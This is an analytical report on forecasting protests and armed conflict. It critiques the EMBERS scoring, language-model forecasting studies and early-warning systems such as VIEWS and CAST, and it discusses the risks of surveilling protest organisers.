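The precision and recall figures depend heavily on the rule for matching warnings to protests. Under Ramakrishnan and colleagues' basic rule, a warning could match a protest if both were in the same country, the predicted date was within seven days of the real one, and the warning came before the first newspaper report. An optional condition required the two places to be within 300 km of each other. Without it, a warning about Rio de Janeiro could count as a hit because of a protest in Manaus, on the other side of Brazil. The distance would lower the warning's quality score but not the system's precision. Muthiah and colleagues do not say whether the 300 km condition applied to the results in the table.

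An algorithm matched warnings to protests one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total quality, so EMBERS could not get credit for the same protest more than once. But where protests are frequent and the matching rule is loose, almost any warning can be matched as long as unmatched protests remain.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' country results for one month suggest that this happened. In seven of the ten countries, either precision or recall was exactly 1. In Brazil, for example, recall was 1.00 and precision was 0.45. Every Brazilian protest was matched to a warning, but the system issued about 2.2 warnings per protest, so more than half of the warnings went unmatched. If nearly everything can match, precision and recall mostly reflect whether there were more warnings or more protests.

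The same arithmetic helps explain the yearly results. The number of matches equals precision times the number of warnings, and also recall times the number of protests, so recall divided by precision gives the number of warnings per protest. That ratio was about 1.36 in month 12, 0.69 in month 24 and 0.91 in month 36. Precision rose from 0.59 to 0.94 in the second year, while the system went from issuing more warnings than there were protests to issuing far fewer. Some of the improvement was probably real, because quality also rose, but some of it came from issuing fewer warnings per protest.

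A high quality score is harder to get this way, but 3.4 out of 4 is less impressive than it looks. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared EMBERS with a simple model that issued warnings at the rate of the previous three months. Over the last four months of 2013, with partial credit for distance, the simple model averaged about 2.9 and EMBERS about 3.4. EMBERS also produced almost twice as many perfect scores that year. It clearly used information beyond the recent rate of events, but that rate alone was enough to get most of the points.

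EMBERS's probabilities added less information than their scores suggest. In month 36, 87% of warnings matched a protest. Giving every warning a probability of 87% would have earned a probability score of 0.887, slightly above the 0.88 that EMBERS achieved. In months 12 and 24, using each month's match rate in the same way would have beaten EMBERS by a wider margin. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody could have known those percentages in advance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues show that warnings with higher probabilities did match more often, so an analyst could use the probabilities to decide what to read first, but they were less reliable as estimates of how likely a protest was.

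### Reading public calls to protest

Much of the information EMBERS used came from protest organisers. In *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators*, Muthiah, Huang and colleagues (2016) searched for earlier public messages about a sample of 288 protests. They found such messages for 225 (78%), judged 49 to be spontaneous, and could not classify the remaining 14.

The planned-protest model turned these messages into warnings in four steps. It first searched for phrases that suggest a plan, such as "plan" and "protest" close together in a sentence. The team had collected 112 phrases for news and blogs and 156 for tweets, starting with a few from experts and using software to find more. The model ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets. It then looked for a future date and worked out which day an expression like "Friday" meant, correctly about 80% of the time. Next it identified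 the place the text was about. An article might mention several towns, and "Los Angeles" could be in California, Chile or Argentina, so the software used clues such as the other places in the text and the population of each candidate. Finally, it issued a warning for that place and day.

In March 2014 this model alone had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.51 under the 300 km condition. It therefore anticipated about half of the protests that MITRE recorded in ten countries just from reading announcements. Recall varied widely by country, from 0.80 in Argentina and Chile and 0.69 in Venezuela to 0.06 in Ecuador and 0.03 in El Salvador. Muthiah, Huang and colleagues attribute the low figures to the small presence of such countries on social media.

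The average lead time of these warnings was 4.08 days, less than half the 8.88 days that Ramakrishnan and colleagues report for the whole system in one month of about the same period. Other warnings must have raised the average, likely including those from the baseline model, which were routinely issued two weeks ahead. A forecast that teachers who have marched several times this season will march again in two weeks has a long lead time, but it is not what most people would have in mind on hearing that a system can foresee protests ten days in advance.

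Most of the useful announcements were in the ordinary press. The planned-protest model had a recall of 0.35 with news and blogs, 0.15 with Twitter and 0.03 with Facebook. The team also tested the whole system with sources removed, and the table shows the change in each measure as a percentage of its original value.

| Sources removed | Quality | Lead time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
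| News and blogs | −16% | −55% | +35% | −14% |
| Social media | +8% | +30% | +79% | −33% |

Without social media, EMBERS would have missed a third of the protests it otherwise caught, but its remaining warnings would have come earlier and been 79% more precise. Since precision cannot exceed 100%, a gain that large means precision was at most 56% with social media included. The version tested was therefore less precise than the one that produced the results for months 24 and 36, and the exact percentages may not apply to that version.

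Muthiah, Huang and colleagues built the planned-protest model in only three months and estimate that maintaining it took a quarter of one engineer's time. A government could have read public calls to protest this way in 2012 without a language model, although it would have needed commercial language software and experts to check the phrases.

The 78% figure may not hold elsewhere, because it comes from protests that newspapers reported, mostly in countries where protesting is legal and organisers gain by advertising. The model by Andirin and colleagues implies that organisers who expect the regime to block their protest have reason not to announce it. Venezuela is a partial counterexample, because organisers there kept publishing dates and places in early 2014 while police and soldiers were breaking up their marches, and the planned-protest model did better there than in most of the other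 countries.

### What EMBERS missed

Muthiah and colleagues describe four types of event. EMBERS could forecast planned protests and recurring ones, which happen on a regular schedule, like the weekly gatherings in Argentina of mothers whose children disappeared under the dictatorship. Spontaneous protests depend on a trigger and are difficult to forecast because the forecaster has to identify which one of many incidents will provoke people to protest. "Black swans", such as the rapid rise of Islamic State, may be impossible to forecast before they begin.

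The Brazilian protests of June 2013 began spontaneously. City bus fares rose from 3 reais to 3.20, and within weeks millions of people were demonstrating about corruption, public spending and police violence. EMBERS missed the start. Once the movement was under way, it forecast the surge in numbers and the spread to other cities, and it issued an alert for Fortaleza the day before about 5,000 protesters clashed with police near a football stadium there. About 68% of its alerts in this period came from the planned-protest model. EMBERS could follow the uprising because Brazilians were by then announcing their marches, but there had been no comparable announcements before the first ones.

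The EMBERS team also tested the system on "surprising" events, 13 cases in which a country's protests in a month far exceeded what the previous three months would suggest. They found that EMBERS had much better recall than the simple rate-based model. One of the cases was June 2013 in Brazil. A system can miss the beginning of such a month and still do well on it, because most of the protests come later. The rate-based model was also bound to do poorly, since a three-month average responds slowly to a sudden surge. A model based on the previous week's protests would have been harder to beat, as the Bolivian results suggest.

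Two other failures had simpler causes, including trouble reading dates. On 1 December 2014, Mexicans protested across the country over the disappearance of 43 students. They had chosen the anniversary of President Enrique Peña Nieto's inauguration and spread the date on Twitter as "#1DMX". EMBERS forecast a nationwide event for that day, but its software could not read the abbreviation as a date and failed to identify the individual cities, so it badly underestimated the number of protests. In March 2015, when around a million Brazilians demanded the removal of President Dilma Rousseff, EMBERS forecast the start of the protests but not their sudden growth. The team had recently switched to new software for reading dates and had translated its Spanish rules into Portuguese. The translated rules could not interpret phrases such as "catorze dias" (fourteen days), so the planned-protest model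 missed many announcements.

In both cases the information was public, but the software failed to interpret it. A current language model would probably interpret both expressions correctly, so an AI assistant could easily fix this kind of failure. The miss of June 2013 is different, because more careful reading would not have shown that a rise of 20 centavos would bring out millions when earlier rises had not.

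All of these results are more than ten years old. EMBERS relied on free access to Twitter and to a Facebook service for searching public events, which both companies have since restricted. In July 2014 its operators also extended it to seven countries in the Middle East and North Africa, where organisers often faced greater risks, but the published scores are for Latin America. The Bolivian study is much more recent and uses stricter baselines, and it found only a small benefit from news. However, both it and the instability model with data up to 2023 were tested on past data. The EMBERS results are still useful because an outside organisation scored its warnings as they arrived, which has not been done for either of the other two.

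### The warning for Caracas

The EMBERS summary that named Leopoldo López is the clearest example of such a system's dual use. The warning was for a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February 2014, the day López surrendered to the National Guard at a rally there. He spent more than three years in a military prison before the authorities moved him to house arrest.

There is no evidence that Venezuela's government had the forecast, and it did not need it. A judge had ordered López's arrest several days earlier, and López had announced in a video that he would march on the 18th and turn himself in. The warning drew on an article from 17 February, so EMBERS cannot have issued it much before the march. The summary repeats a publicly announced plan for supporters to walk to the Interior Ministry.

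For a less famous organiser in a smaller town, the same output could matter much more. Police there may not know who is behind a march, and EMBERS collected much of the information they would want. Its cascade model recorded which Twitter users had prompted others to post, and Facebook event pages sometimes gave a location down to the street. The system also kept an audit trail linking every warning to the messages behind it. This is good practice because it lets analysts check the evidence for a warning, but it also leads them to the people who wrote the messages. Although EMBERS made forecasts about places, it stored enough data for someone else to build forecasts about individuals.

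The names it produced were not reliable either. The Caracas summary also lists President Nicolás Maduro, whom the crowd wanted to remove, as a major player alongside López. It attributes the protest to people from the business sector, and it dates one of Maduro's accusations to December 2014, ten months after the warning. The software had evidently gathered names from articles without distinguishing the protest's organisers from its target. An analyst who knew Venezuela would have dismissed these errors, but a police officer given unfamiliar names from a provincial town might not have known which ones to discount.

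Muthiah and colleagues note that the analysts who received the warnings worked in several branches of government. Gabriel Grill's 2021 article *Future Protest Made Risky* criticises research and commercial products that predict unrest from social media for treating protest as a risk to manage. This criticism is only partly fair to the EMBERS team, who value protest as a signal to governments. Muthiah, Huang and colleagues list helping governments to prioritise grievances as a use of forecasting, but they also list travel warnings, supply chains and the preparedness of law enforcement.

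The criticism applies better to how IARPA measured success. Its five targets covered how early, precise and complete the warnings were, but not what anyone did with them. If a mayor headed off a march over a bus drivers' dispute, the effect on the scores would have been the same whether the mayor settled the dispute or jailed the drivers.

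## Experiments with language models as forecasters

A language model can forecast from what it learned in training alone, or from recent material supplied with the question, such as news articles, event counts or search results. A ministry asking about next month's fuel protests needs recent material, because the model's training data stops at a date called the training cutoff and doesn't include this month's price rise.

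### Memory or foresight

The training cutoff also makes language models hard to test on past events. A statistical model fitted to data from before 2009 contains no information about the Arab uprisings of 2011, but the training data of a language model released in 2024 probably includes thousands of accounts of them. If researchers ask that language model to "forecast" whether Tunisians will rise up in 2011, it may answer correctly only because its training data included the outcome.

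*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this problem undermined several claims in 2024 that models were close to the best human forecasters. Some studies used events from before the cutoff. Others let the models search the web, and the results included pages written after the outcome was known. Some had too few questions to support their conclusions.

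Testing models only on events after their training cutoff helps, but Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ForecastBench* that cutoff dates are often estimates and that later rounds of training can add newer information. Keeping later information out of searches is also difficult. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) restricted searches by date, used a language model to screen the results, limited data tools to earlier information and blocked the sites that held the answers. A later check still found information from after the forecast date in about 1.5% of the remaining search results. The safest test is to ask about events that haven't happened yet.

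### Two tests on armed conflict

In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, a smaller model that anyone can download, forecast conflict with and without recent news and data. The tests covered Ethiopia, Somalia, Sudan, Iran and Israel, month by month from 2020 to 2024. For each month, the models labeled the situation as escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace, and estimated the number of deaths. They did this once from their training alone and once with a summary of the previous three months' news, two measures of how hostile the coverage was, and weekly death counts.

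The main score was F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Averaging it over the four labels prevents a model from scoring well by recognising only the most common one. Without news, GPT-4's average score ranged from 0.12 in Somalia to 0.21 in Sudan. With news, it rose to 0.33 in Sudan and from 0.16 to 0.20 in Iran, but fell to 0.10 in Somalia. In Iran, however, the share of months GPT-4 labelled correctly fell from 47% to 34%.

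The figures for the other two countries, Ethiopia and Israel, are unreliable. Ethiopia's are identical with and without news. Israel's figures for GPT-4 with news match those for LLaMA-2 without news to four decimal places on every measure, which looks like a copying error. The paper's conclusion that news improves GPT-4's forecasts therefore rests on mixed results from three countries.

GPT-4 seemed to do much better when the researchers converted its death estimates into labels, but its precision and recall in all five countries are exactly what a model would get by giving the same label every month. Without news, it was right in 83% of months in Somalia and 75% in Iran, which the researchers took as a sign that it had learned useful patterns. But its average recall in Iran was exactly 0.25, as it would be if it caught every case of one label and none of the other three. The 75% would then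 be the share of months with that label. The study did not include a simple baseline, which would have shown this.

Nemkova's later study, *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, did include baselines. It tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B on predicting whether a country's deaths in armed conflict over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. Deaths exceeded that threshold in 132 of 660 test cases across 22 countries. The most demanding baseline was a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, that used eleven features of recent violence but not the country's identity. The study also grouped countries by the number of English-language news articles per recorded conflict event, which ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. The table gives F1 scores.

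| Forecaster | Thinly reported countries | Middle group | Heavily reported countries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

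Without event counts, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from thinly reported countries. An aid agency using it in South Sudan would have received the same warning every month and learned nothing about when to expect escalation. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in the heavily reported countries, so it missed all five escalations there, including Israel in October 2023. Some models' training ended after the test period began, but any memory of those events could only have improved their forecasts, so it cannot explain the poor results.

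The study attributes these errors to thin reporting, but its results for individual countries only partly support that explanation. Llama also predicted escalation in all 30 test months for Israel, the most heavily reported country, although escalation happened there in only one of them. It predicted escalation every month for Ukraine and Haiti too. Its predictions seem to have followed countries' reputations for violence, and some thinly reported countries are known for being very violent.

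The effect of adding event counts is also hard to interpret. The regression used deaths from the most recent weeks, which are closely related to the outcome. The language models received three monthly event counts from before those weeks and no death counts. Their lower scores show that adding a small amount of poorly chosen data can make a forecast worse, but the models might have done better with the regression's inputs.

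These studies are about deaths in war, and they used models that are now old (LLaMA-2 from 2023, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 from 2024). None of the models could search for news or gather evidence in several steps, as current assistants do, so their scores are weak evidence of what a government could get from an assistant in December 2026. Thin reporting is likely to remain a problem, because assistants cannot find articles that were never written. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that searching the open web can also expose a forecaster to fabricated evidence. In a town with only two recent news stories, one invented call to protest could make up much of the evidence.

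### Comparison with skilled human forecasters

Newer models have done far better on general questions about the future. Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench, a test with new questions every two weeks about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. In 2024, the median forecasts of 39 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better), against 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model did no better than the public even though, for questions from prediction markets, it was given the crowd forecasts from those markets.

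By July 2026 that gap had closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters, and so was the accuracy of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

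Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply on behalf of the superforecasters, objects that the humans made their forecasts in 2024 and have not competed since. The institute adjusts for differences between the questions, but it accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

A contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this objection because people and AI systems compete in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

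AI systems can now match teams of very good human forecasters on general questions. Most of the leading systems are specialised products, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them. On that estimate, a ministry could soon get similar accuracy from an ordinary subscription.

Some of this accuracy comes from existing forecasts. ForecastBench gives participants the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, including the superforecasters, had improved on that price after allowing for the number of tests. An assistant asked whether bus drivers will block a road in a provincial town would have no market price to start from, because few people bet on protests like that.

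### How far this carries over to protest

ForecastBench includes questions about protest, which it generates from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest around the world. Karger and colleagues give the example of whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. About half of the questions in their original collection came from ACLED, though each test draws equally from all nine sources. The parity result combines the ACLED questions with others about French temperatures, share prices and chess ratings, so it doesn't show how well AI systems forecast protest.

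The question format also makes the task easier than the ministry's. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that all the ACLED questions follow one of two templates. A forecaster can do well on such questions by looking up past counts and calculating how often they rise, and the Forecasting Research Institute says that language models are particularly well suited to this. Predicting that Brazil would have more protests in June 2013 than in May would have counted as correct on such a question, even if the forecaster did not foresee that a bus fare increase would set them off, or in which city.

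Murphy provides some evidence that AI systems do more than look up past rates. His system, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 200 questions generated from ACLED and the other databases. Its Brier score was about 0.14, roughly 20% better than the score of about 0.17 for a baseline that used historical rates. The system had no statistically significant advantage over the crowd on 200 market questions. It seems to have helped most where no good forecast already existed, as is usual for local protest.

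A current assistant would probably beat simple historical rates at forecasting how much protest a country will have. None of these tests measured whether it could predict which quiet town will have unrest next week. In the Bolivian roadblock study, which is closer to that task, news headlines barely improved forecasts made a week ahead. An assistant that could read whole articles and follow up on them might do better.

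### Better probabilities, cheaper analysis and facts about people

An assistant could give a ministry a more accurate probability of unrest, make the analysis cheaper, or combine scattered facts about the people involved. Nearly all of these experiments measure only how accurate the probabilities are.

Many governments already have some kind of forecast, so the useful comparison is between that forecast alone and the same forecast with a language model's help. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, show that a model can help even if it is the worse forecaster. Let *g* be the existing forecast, *f* the model's forecast and *y* the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The combined forecast moves some fraction *λ* of the way from *g* towards *f*. If *e* = *g* − *y* is the existing forecast's error and *d* = *f* − *g* is the disagreement, the combined forecast has a Brier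 score of

mean(*e*²) + 2*λ* mean(*de*) + *λ*² mean(*d*²).

The best choice of *λ* lowers the score by mean(*de*)² / mean(*d*²). The model therefore helps if its disagreements with the existing forecast tend to be in the opposite direction to that forecast's errors, even when the disagreements are much too large.

Suppose protests will occur in two of ten districts, and a statistical system gives every district a 20% chance. A language model gives those two districts 80% and the other eight 60%. The model's forecasts are far too high overall, and its Brier score of 0.296 is much worse than the system's 0.160. But because the model gives somewhat higher probabilities to the right districts, moving the system's forecasts 16% of the way towards the model's improves the system's score to 0.155. The two districts then get about 30% and the others about 26%.

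Tiwari and colleagues found gains of about this size in practice. They tested four open models on 4,974 questions, including some from ACLED, without letting them search. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but combining all the forecasts improved on the existing ones by 3.35%. The models contributed more when the market or forecasting crowd had fewer participants. A gain of 3% would rarely move a regime's estimate across the cutoff at which it blocks a protest. The change could be much larger for a government with no existing forecast.

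These studies discuss the cost of analysis only briefly. Nemkova and colleagues spent $150 on OpenAI's models for roughly 600 monthly forecasts, or about 25 cents each. At that price, a daily forecast for each of 300 districts would cost $75 a day. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters would charge thousands of dollars and take weeks to work on a single problem. Low cost could matter more than small gains in accuracy, because it would let a provincial police force or a small aid group that could never have built EMBERS afford regular forecasts. But none of the experiments gave officials an assistant and measured how much time it saved them or whether it changed their decisions.

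The closest evidence on joining facts about people comes from a system that does not use a large language model. In *Planned Event Forecasting using Future Mentions and Related Entity Extraction*, Shukla and Sanghvi (2025) collected 26,219 articles from Indian newspapers between January and March 2017. Like the planned-protest model in EMBERS, their software looked for announcements of future protests, then extracted the date, the place, and the people and organisations involved. They criticise the earlier EMBERS work for leaving out the people and organisations, and say their method fixes this.

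Shukla and Sanghvi's software found relevant articles with 85% precision and 69.5% recall. It then had to separate people involved in a protest from people whom an article merely mentioned. In their example, it would be wrong to count Prime Minister Narendra Modi as involved because he called a meeting about a protest, an error similar to the one EMBERS made with Nicolás Maduro. For statements linking people, organisations, dates and places to a protest, precision was 64.3% and recall 63%, so more than a third of the statements the software selected were wrong. These figures measure how well it extracted information from news articles. Shukla and Sanghvi did not check whether the protests took place.

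The paper's intended users are "administrative officials", who could use the forecasts to "take necessary action", but it does not say what action. A current assistant could probably extract the names more accurately, and it could also search for each person's employer, past protests and associates. None of these experiments measures how well it would do that, or how often it would connect the wrong person to a march.

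## Early warning for aid, civilian protection and insurance

Aid agencies already act on some forecasts before a disaster happens. In the Philippines, the UN's humanitarian office releases money ahead of a typhoon if there is more than a 50% chance that the storm will damage 80,000 houses in a given area (OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data, 2022). *An Agenda for Expanding Forecast-Based Action to Situations of Conflict* (Wagner and Jaime, 2020) argues for doing something similar before outbreaks of violence. If that worked, it would be a strong argument for forecasting unrest, because food and mediators could arrive before the violence.

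### Four systems that forecast political violence

The oldest of the best-known systems is the Political Instability Task Force, a group of university scholars under the CIA who began advising the US government in 1994 on which states were vulnerable to failure. Murphy, Sharpe and Huang (2024), in *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting*, credit its reports with prompting much later research. Its best-known model, which Goldstone and colleagues published in 2010, distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable with over 80% accuracy, two years ahead. Because new crises are rare, a model with that accuracy still produces many false warnings.

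Three newer systems publish their forecasts openly. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, which makes monthly forecasts up to three years ahead, according to Uppsala University's *VIEWS*. ACLED, which compiles the database of political violence and protest, runs the Conflict Alert System (CAST) and describes how it works in *CAST methodology*. Rauh and his co-authors built conflictforecast.org, which relies heavily on newspaper text, to predict sudden outbreaks of conflict in peaceful countries. The University of Cambridge lists the British foreign office and Spain's central bank as its main funders.

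| System | What it forecasts | Area | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Instability Task Force | Civil war or the collapse of a democracy | Country | Two years |
| VIEWS | Deaths in fighting that involves a state | Country; smaller squares in Africa and the Middle East | Each month for up to three years |
| CAST | Number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians | Province, country, world | Six periods of four weeks |
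| conflictforecast.org | Risk that killing begins, or that deaths pass 50 in a month | Country; squares of 55 × 55 km | Three or twelve months |

PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the funders of the VIEWS forecasting system, names the British, German and Canadian governments as users. It also reports that more than 2,300 people downloaded VIEWS data from a UN platform in 2025.

None of the four systems forecasts peaceful protest, although CAST uses past protests as an input. The shortest period any of them covers is four weeks. They are too coarse to guide the police at a particular march, but they might help an aid agency decide where to store food for the next few months. An army could also use them to choose which province to garrison.

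### Continuing wars and new ones

VIEWS correctly predicted six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024, according to PRIO (2025). Wars often last more than a year, so repeating the previous year's list might have done about as well. The forecast death tolls can also change quickly. In late 2025, the projection for Sudan in 2026 more than doubled within a month. For Ukraine, VIEWS projected 28,300 battle deaths in 2026, less than half the 59,600 that researchers had already counted in 2025. PRIO says the system allows for the possibility that the war will end and tends to produce conservative forecasts.

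CAST predicts global totals fairly accurately. ACLED (2025) reports that it predicted 14,583 violent events for May 2025 and that the true number was 8% higher. For December 2024, ACLED reported an overestimate of 16%. Global totals hide errors at the country level, though, because overestimates in some countries cancel underestimates in others. In May 2025, the number of violent events was within 5% of the forecast in only five of the countries that had at least 20.

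India was among that month's largest underestimates, probably in part because India and Pakistan fought for four days in May. The month before, ACLED's head wrote in *The Raleigh Report* that no model could improve on a casual observer's guess that the two countries would fight soon (Raleigh, 2025). She wants her field to "stop pretending we accurately predict conflict". She is criticising long-range forecasting, especially of new wars, and she defends short-range warnings like CAST's that extend patterns analysts can already see. She has an interest in this argument because her organisation's main business is monitoring, but the results of a forecasting competition give it some support.

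For that competition, 13 research institutions submitted forecasts of deaths in armed conflict from July 2024 to June 2025, before anyone knew the outcomes. PRIO reported that Conflictology, a benchmark the organisers had included for comparison, was leading for both countries and smaller areas as of February 2025. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), which describes one of the competing models, says that Conflictology uses an area's death counts for the previous 12 months as its forecast, with each count equally likely. If nobody died in nine of those months and 20 people died in each of the other three, it gives a 75% chance of no deaths and a 25% chance of 20.

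Conflictology therefore gives an area that has been quiet for a year a zero chance of violence, so it can never predict the onset of violence. It can still lead the rankings because of how the main score works. The score extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to numbers of deaths. Suppose 1,000 areas have been quiet for a year and ten of them are about to have five deaths each. Conflictology predicts no deaths anywhere and gets an average score of 0.050.

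Suppose a better model identifies 50 areas that contain five of the ten outbreaks. It gives each of them a 10% chance of five deaths, and every other area a chance of about 0.5%. An aid agency would find this very useful, because it could catch half of the outbreaks by watching a twentieth of the areas. But the average score improves only to about 0.047. A confident forecast that was wrong by 50 deaths in a single war zone would worsen the score as much as missing all ten outbreaks. A research team trying to win would therefore do better to work on forecasting the wars already under way.

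Those wars are also easier to forecast. The armies and the front line are already in place, and last month's deaths are a good guide to next month's. Before a war starts, a country's record of deaths is mostly zeros, as it is in countries that stay peaceful. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2019 after making peace with Eritrea. In November 2020 he sent troops into Tigray and began a war that, as Murphy and colleagues note, the international community had largely failed to anticipate. A 2022 research review by the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data found that past conflict was the best predictor of violence but was useful only for ongoing conflicts.

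Conflictforecast.org tries to get around this problem by using newspapers, which may report rising tension before anyone dies. One of the site's developers, quoted by the University of Cambridge, called its risk estimates "ambitious" because they emphasise countries without recent violence. OCHA's centre found that the best models it reviewed did not significantly outperform simple ones built only on past conflict.

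False alarms are common even where the task is easier. The Water, Peace and Security partnership's warning tool predicts new or continuing conflict with at least ten deaths over the next 12 months. The World Resources Institute hosts the data, and its *Conflict Forecast* (2024) warns that half of the tool's conflict predictions are false positives. Some of the correct predictions must be for conflicts already under way, so fewer than half of its predictions of new conflict are probably correct.

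A forecast's measured accuracy also depends on which database it is checked against. Murphy and colleagues point out that ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths in Mexico in 2021, while Uppsala's conflict database recorded 28. ACLED counts attacks by unnamed armed groups and Uppsala does not. A warning about Mexico could therefore be correct by one database's count and a false alarm by the other's.

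### From warning to protection

PRIO does not know whether its forecasts have protected anyone. It reports that several organisations working in crisis areas include VIEWS forecasts in the information they use for decisions, but that political sensitivities leave it with "no means to know exactly" what role the forecasts play. It describes one notable exception, a project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) that aims to build the forecasts into a financing mechanism that would release money before a food crisis. The mechanism had not launched when PRIO reported in February 2026.

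The funder's reporting form includes a sample answer about Akobo County in South Sudan. In that example, forecasts of displacement rose in May 2024, and an aid programme responded by bringing together more than 200 local leaders, young people and officials for talks. Akobo then had 2,800 fewer displaced people than neighbouring areas, though the difference might have had other causes. PRIO's own answers contain no result like this.

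Conflict data influences where aid money goes, but the clearest examples come from monitoring violence that has already happened, which requires no forecast. ACLED reports that its event records feed into an index that the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund uses to help decide where to send money. The index scores countries from 0 to 100 on need and risk.

Kenya offers a more direct case of warning and response. More than 1,000 people died in violence after its December 2007 election. By the 2013 election, Kenyan government bodies, peace groups and the UN Development Programme were running Uwiano, a platform that let people report threats and rising tension by free text message so that local peace committees or the police could step in. That election was much calmer. But Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, whose supporters had been on opposing sides in 2007, ran on a joint ticket, Kenya had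 a new constitution, and the police deployed heavily. Comparing the two elections therefore cannot isolate the effect of the text messages. A comparison of similar districts with and without the reporting line would be more convincing. Uwiano also relied on residents' reports, so even a clear success would provide little evidence about statistical forecasts.

There is some evidence that peacekeeping can reduce conflict. *Breaking the trend* (Macis, Tagliapietra and colleagues, 2024) cites a simulation by Hegre, Hultman and Nygård in which three or four more countries would have been in major conflict by 2013 if the UN had stopped peacekeeping after 2001. This supports sending peacekeepers, but it does not show that better forecasts would have led the UN to send more of them.

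Sometimes officials have a warning and do nothing. Murphy and colleagues give the example of Rwanda, where apathy was widespread before the genocide of 1994. They also cite an evaluation that found the UN poorly organised to collect and analyse the evidence it had, so the failure was partly one of forecasting. Even when agencies are willing to act, relief funding can take weeks or months to arrange, according to the Global Donor Platform for Rural Development's *Turning risk into response*. Raleigh suspects that long-range forecasts can also serve as a distraction, because officials discussing the next five years aren't asked why they don't know what will happen next week.

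Another obstacle is that aid agencies cannot work out what people will need from a forecast of violence alone. The number of houses a typhoon will damage is a reasonable guide to how many families will need shelter. But some conflict models predict events as small as a single death in a country in a month, which is no guide to how many people will go hungry or leave home. In 2022, OCHA's centre saw no immediate use for conflict forecasts in triggering aid. It recommended more work on predicting the consequences of conflict, including conflicts already under way. This may be easier than predicting a war's first battle, and it is much needed. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) reports that armed violence is driving hunger in 14 of the world's 16 hunger hotspots, and it is developing its own forecasts of conflict and displacement.

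OCHA's centre also suggested using superforecasters and local information, but noted that a network of human forecasters requires a lot of time and money. AI assistants could reduce both, and could read local reports that a global model leaves out. An agency would still need money and a plan ready before the warning came.

### Is it worth acting on warnings that are often wrong?

*The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the IMF and several universities, estimates that each dollar spent on prevention returns between $26 and $75 in countries without recent violence, and as much as $103 in countries with it. The simulations combine machine-learning forecasts with a method for choosing the best policy over time, and they account for the cost of acting on uncertain forecasts. Prevention here mainly means sound economic policy, with international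 support.

Their lowest estimate, a return of $26 per dollar spent on prevention, can show how inaccurate warnings could be before prevention stopped paying for itself. The $26 is an average across places where conflict was coming and places where it was not. Suppose half of the warnings were false, as with the Water, Peace and Security tool, and that money spent on false alarms achieved nothing. Each dollar spent on a correct warning would then have to return $52. If *p* is the precision, or the share of warnings that are correct, the average return per dollar is 52*p*.

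| Precision | False alarms per correct warning | Return per $1 spent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | $26.00 |
| 10% | 9 | $5.20 |
| 5% | 19 | $2.60 |
| 2% | 49 | $1.04 |

On these assumptions, prevention would pay for itself even if 49 warnings in 50 were wrong. If prevention were only a tenth as effective, a dollar spent on a correct warning would return $5.20, and at least 19% of warnings would have to be correct to break even. Rauh, Seimon and colleagues, in *If You Only Have a Hammer*, find that the benefits of prevention are substantial but depend critically on governments using forecasting systematically.

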